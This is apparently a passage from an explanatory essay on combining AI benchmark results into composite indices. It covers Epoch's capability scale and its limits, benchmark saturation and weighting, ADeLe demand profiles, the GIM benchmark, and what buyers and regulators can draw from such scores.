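C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

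Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability and hardly at all outside it.

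Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both puzzles and open-ended work, but the index does not require a model to have taken either kind of test. A model qualifies with four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, whatever the benchmarks are. Some open-ended tests are also hard to include because Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report only Elo ratings, since the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. GDPval can be included because its results are percentages.

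The formula also cannot represent a system that is good at one kind of test and bad at another. Suppose a new system scores 90% on ARC-AGI and 20% on WeirdML, and has no other scores. Separately, the two results imply capabilities of about 156 and 128. With the benchmarks' values held fixed, the least-squares method that Ho and colleagues used would put the system at about 150, level with GPT-5. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, so the estimate describes neither result well. An evaluator who saw only the index would not know about the gap between the two results.

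Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's capabilities. They used one for simplicity, then looked for cases where it failed. Among the 2025 models they studied, Claude did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires identifying places in pictures. The single number still worked fairly well overall, predicting METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, which means it accounted for 85% of the variation in them (on a logarithmic scale). The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

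That is good evidence that a composite can forecast better than a typical benchmark. Some of the agreement may only reflect newer models being better at everything. The comparison would also be harder to repeat now, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index, which in itself makes the two agree more closely.

### When every model passes a component

A test's official weight says little about its influence once the best models all do well on it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 65% on Epoch's own work tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% and 82%. The table combines the two results with different weights on the puzzles:

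| Weight on puzzles | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| 80% | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| 90% | 96.5 | 96.1 |

The puzzles change which model ranks first only if they make up more than 88% of the total score. If Fable also reached 100%, no puzzle weight below 100% could put Astra ahead.

When two components vary independently, each one's influence on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If the best models' puzzle scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and their work scores have one of 15 points, then with equal weights the puzzles have a fifteenth as much influence as the work tests. A tester could equalize their influence by dividing each score by its test's standard deviation. But if the puzzle test is saturated, most of the remaining spread among top models may be chance, and rescaling would then make half of the composite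 mostly noise.

Epoch's formula has the same limit. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a single benchmark can place a model on Epoch's scale. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% would imply a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4. This calculation probably overstates the problem because it assumes that chance error is the same at every score. In Epoch's current model, chance error shrinks near 0% and 100%, which would make the uncertainty at 95% a little over twice as large as at 50%, instead of about five times.

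Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by replacing tests in its index. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This keeps the index useful for ranking new models, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Epoch can keep old and new benchmarks on one scale because enough models have been tested on both.

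Dropping a saturated test causes another problem if the composite is supposed to define general intelligence. Suppose every leading model solves ARC puzzles, so the tester removes them. A later system that was excellent at office work but hopeless at unfamiliar rules would then lose no points for that weakness. The puzzles no longer helped rank the leading models, but they would still have excluded such a system. A tester could avoid both problems by keeping the saturated test as a pass/fail requirement with no weight in the ranking.

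### Profiles instead of a total

Evaluators can report the scores separately instead of combining them, but a list of benchmark results is hard to interpret without knowing what each benchmark demands. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") describes tasks and models in the same terms. The ADeLe Team chose 18 capabilities in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge. Each capability has a rubric for rating how much of it a task demands. A model's profile then shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises.

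The red-line puzzle would presumably get a high rating for reasoning and a very low one for knowledge. Anna's tax case would need some law, a little arithmetic and a lot of judgement about what was relevant. An evaluator using these ratings would check whether the tasks together covered high levels of every demand, whatever their format, rather than specifically requiring a puzzle test and an open-ended test.

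The ratings also show that some tests don't measure what their designers say they do. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the capabilities that designers said they were testing with those the tasks demanded. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine benchmarks, including sets of SAT and LSAT questions. The team used its own 18 categories, which the designers had never seen, so the figures probably make some benchmarks look worse than they are.

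Profiles can also predict results on new tasks. The team tested predictions for 15 models on kinds of task it had not used to make them. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% for a very small Llama model to 85% for GPT-4o. This is accurate enough to be useful for individual questions, which neither Epoch's index nor a benchmark average is designed to predict. But the team first released the study in March 2025 and acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have come out since. The method also may not work as well for a week of professional work.

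A profile can also come from the data instead of a list drawn up in advance. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to Epoch's kind of data and found that a single score no longer worked. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse. The lab had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, out of its single-score version, but it kept them all in a version with four abilities. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 largely defined one of these abilities, and the Remote Labor Index helped define another.

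This seems to support reporting puzzles and long work separately, but the data are very sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. Repeated runs of the analysis also identified different abilities until the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Including people probably helped separate the abilities too, so the result is weaker evidence about differences between models.

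The lab's formula adds up abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another within a single benchmark. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. With so few scores, that failure is weak evidence that abilities compensate for each other. Testers can't yet use the data to choose between an average and a stricter rule, so the choice still depends on what they want to reward.

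### Tasks that need reasoning and knowledge together

Combining scores would be unnecessary if each task already required all the relevant abilities at once. GIM, a benchmark of 820 problems by Patel and colleagues at Meta, is built on this idea. They accept that ARC rigorously separates fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge, but argue that real intellectual work depends on the two acting on each other, citing the psychologist John Carroll's analysis of human abilities. A test that removes knowledge can't measure how well a system uses it. They also object to exams full of obscure facts, on which a model may score higher by having read more rather than by reasoning better.

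One GIM problem changes the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The passenger weighs 60 kg, the raft weighs 70 kg, and a dove provides 5 kg of lift when someone holds it. The problem needs no specialist knowledge, but a model that repeats the textbook answer will get it wrong. Experts wrote the problems without help from language models, and each took about 11 hours of work, including review. The makers keep 205 of the problems private so that they can detect when a model has been trained on the public ones, because it will do better on those.

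Patel and colleagues tested 52 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and withheld some of the results for confidentiality. They used five language models as judges. To estimate ability, they used a formula much like Epoch's, but applied it to individual problems and added a term for how lenient each judge was. The most lenient judge gave scores up to 8.2 percentage points higher than the strictest, but the judges ranked the models almost identically.

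No configuration earned full marks on every attempt for more than about 39% of the problems. The amount of reasoning mattered about as much as the choice of model. Google's Gemma 4 31B had an estimated ability of −0.85 with reasoning off and 0.17 at a medium setting, while the best configuration of any model reached about 1.63. A composite that lists one number per model therefore hides the reasoning setting, which can greatly change the model's rank.

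The study has no scores for people working alone, because its 246 participants could use any tools, including AI. On average they scored 0.13, near the middle of the models, while the top 15 scored 1.73, slightly above the best model. The researchers call this a pilot and warn that it can't show whether people added their own reasoning or only picked the best of several AI answers. The top group's score is probably also too high, because the researchers selected its members by the same scores they reported.

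When a task combines several abilities, a failure is hard to explain. Models' scores varied little between GIM's categories because, according to Patel and colleagues, a typical problem draws on several kinds of reasoning at once. To find out whether a model failed the river problem because it reasoned poorly or because it relied too heavily on the textbook, a researcher would need a simpler test of each. Abstraction tests are useful for this kind of diagnosis.

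GIM is also only a partial substitute for open-ended work. Each problem consists of one question and one reply, and 292 of the 820 have one exact answer. The problem writers also had to rule out other valid interpretations, which excludes much of what makes a client's request difficult. Patel and colleagues object that nobody has shown ARC scores predict practical usefulness. The same objection applies to GIM, since their main checks cover its difficulty, calibration and possible leaks.

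### What buyers and regulators can use

Zhu points out that leaderboard rankings influence what organizations buy and what regulators scrutinize. Artificial Analysis lists hundreds of configurations, and few buyers could try even a tenth of them on their own work. The company admits that its index may not apply to every use, but is confident that it gives a more useful overall comparison than any other metric. Even if that is right, a buyer should treat the index as a way to draw up a shortlist. A firm that wanted help with knowledge work could easily overlook Mistral Large 4 because its total score was 26.0, although it scored 40.6 in that category.

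Developers can also train models to do well on the tests in a popular index. Epoch says there is some evidence that makers of openly available models do this more aggressively, so its index may understate how far those models trail the leading ones. Artificial Analysis responded in September by raising the weight of private material in its index from 20% to 40%. Keeping material private makes the score harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble their own.

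The ADeLe Team's more basic objection to Epoch's index is that a model's place on the scale depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch acknowledges that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed. A buyer comparing two current models can ignore small shifts, but they would matter more to a regulator whose rules applied above a fixed value, because adding a benchmark could move a model across that value. For policymakers, the team sees some merit in the OECD's scales, on which experts assign each system a level. These scales are simpler, but they rely on the experts' judgement instead of test results.

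The trend in a combined score may be more useful to regulators than any single value. Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show whether AI progress is speeding up, but a combined scale can cover several years. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed, so they recommend using it only as a prompt to investigate. In the real data, progress was 1.95 times as fast after about April 2024 as before.

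A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should use a system's highest score rather than any kind of average, because a model that could break into power stations would be dangerous even if it did badly on unrelated tasks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low general score while being very capable in its own field, and it publishes a separate cybersecurity index that includes tests the general one leaves out. Ranking by highest score puts system A first, with 100 to B's 70, but an employer who needed both abilities every day would have good reason to prefer B.
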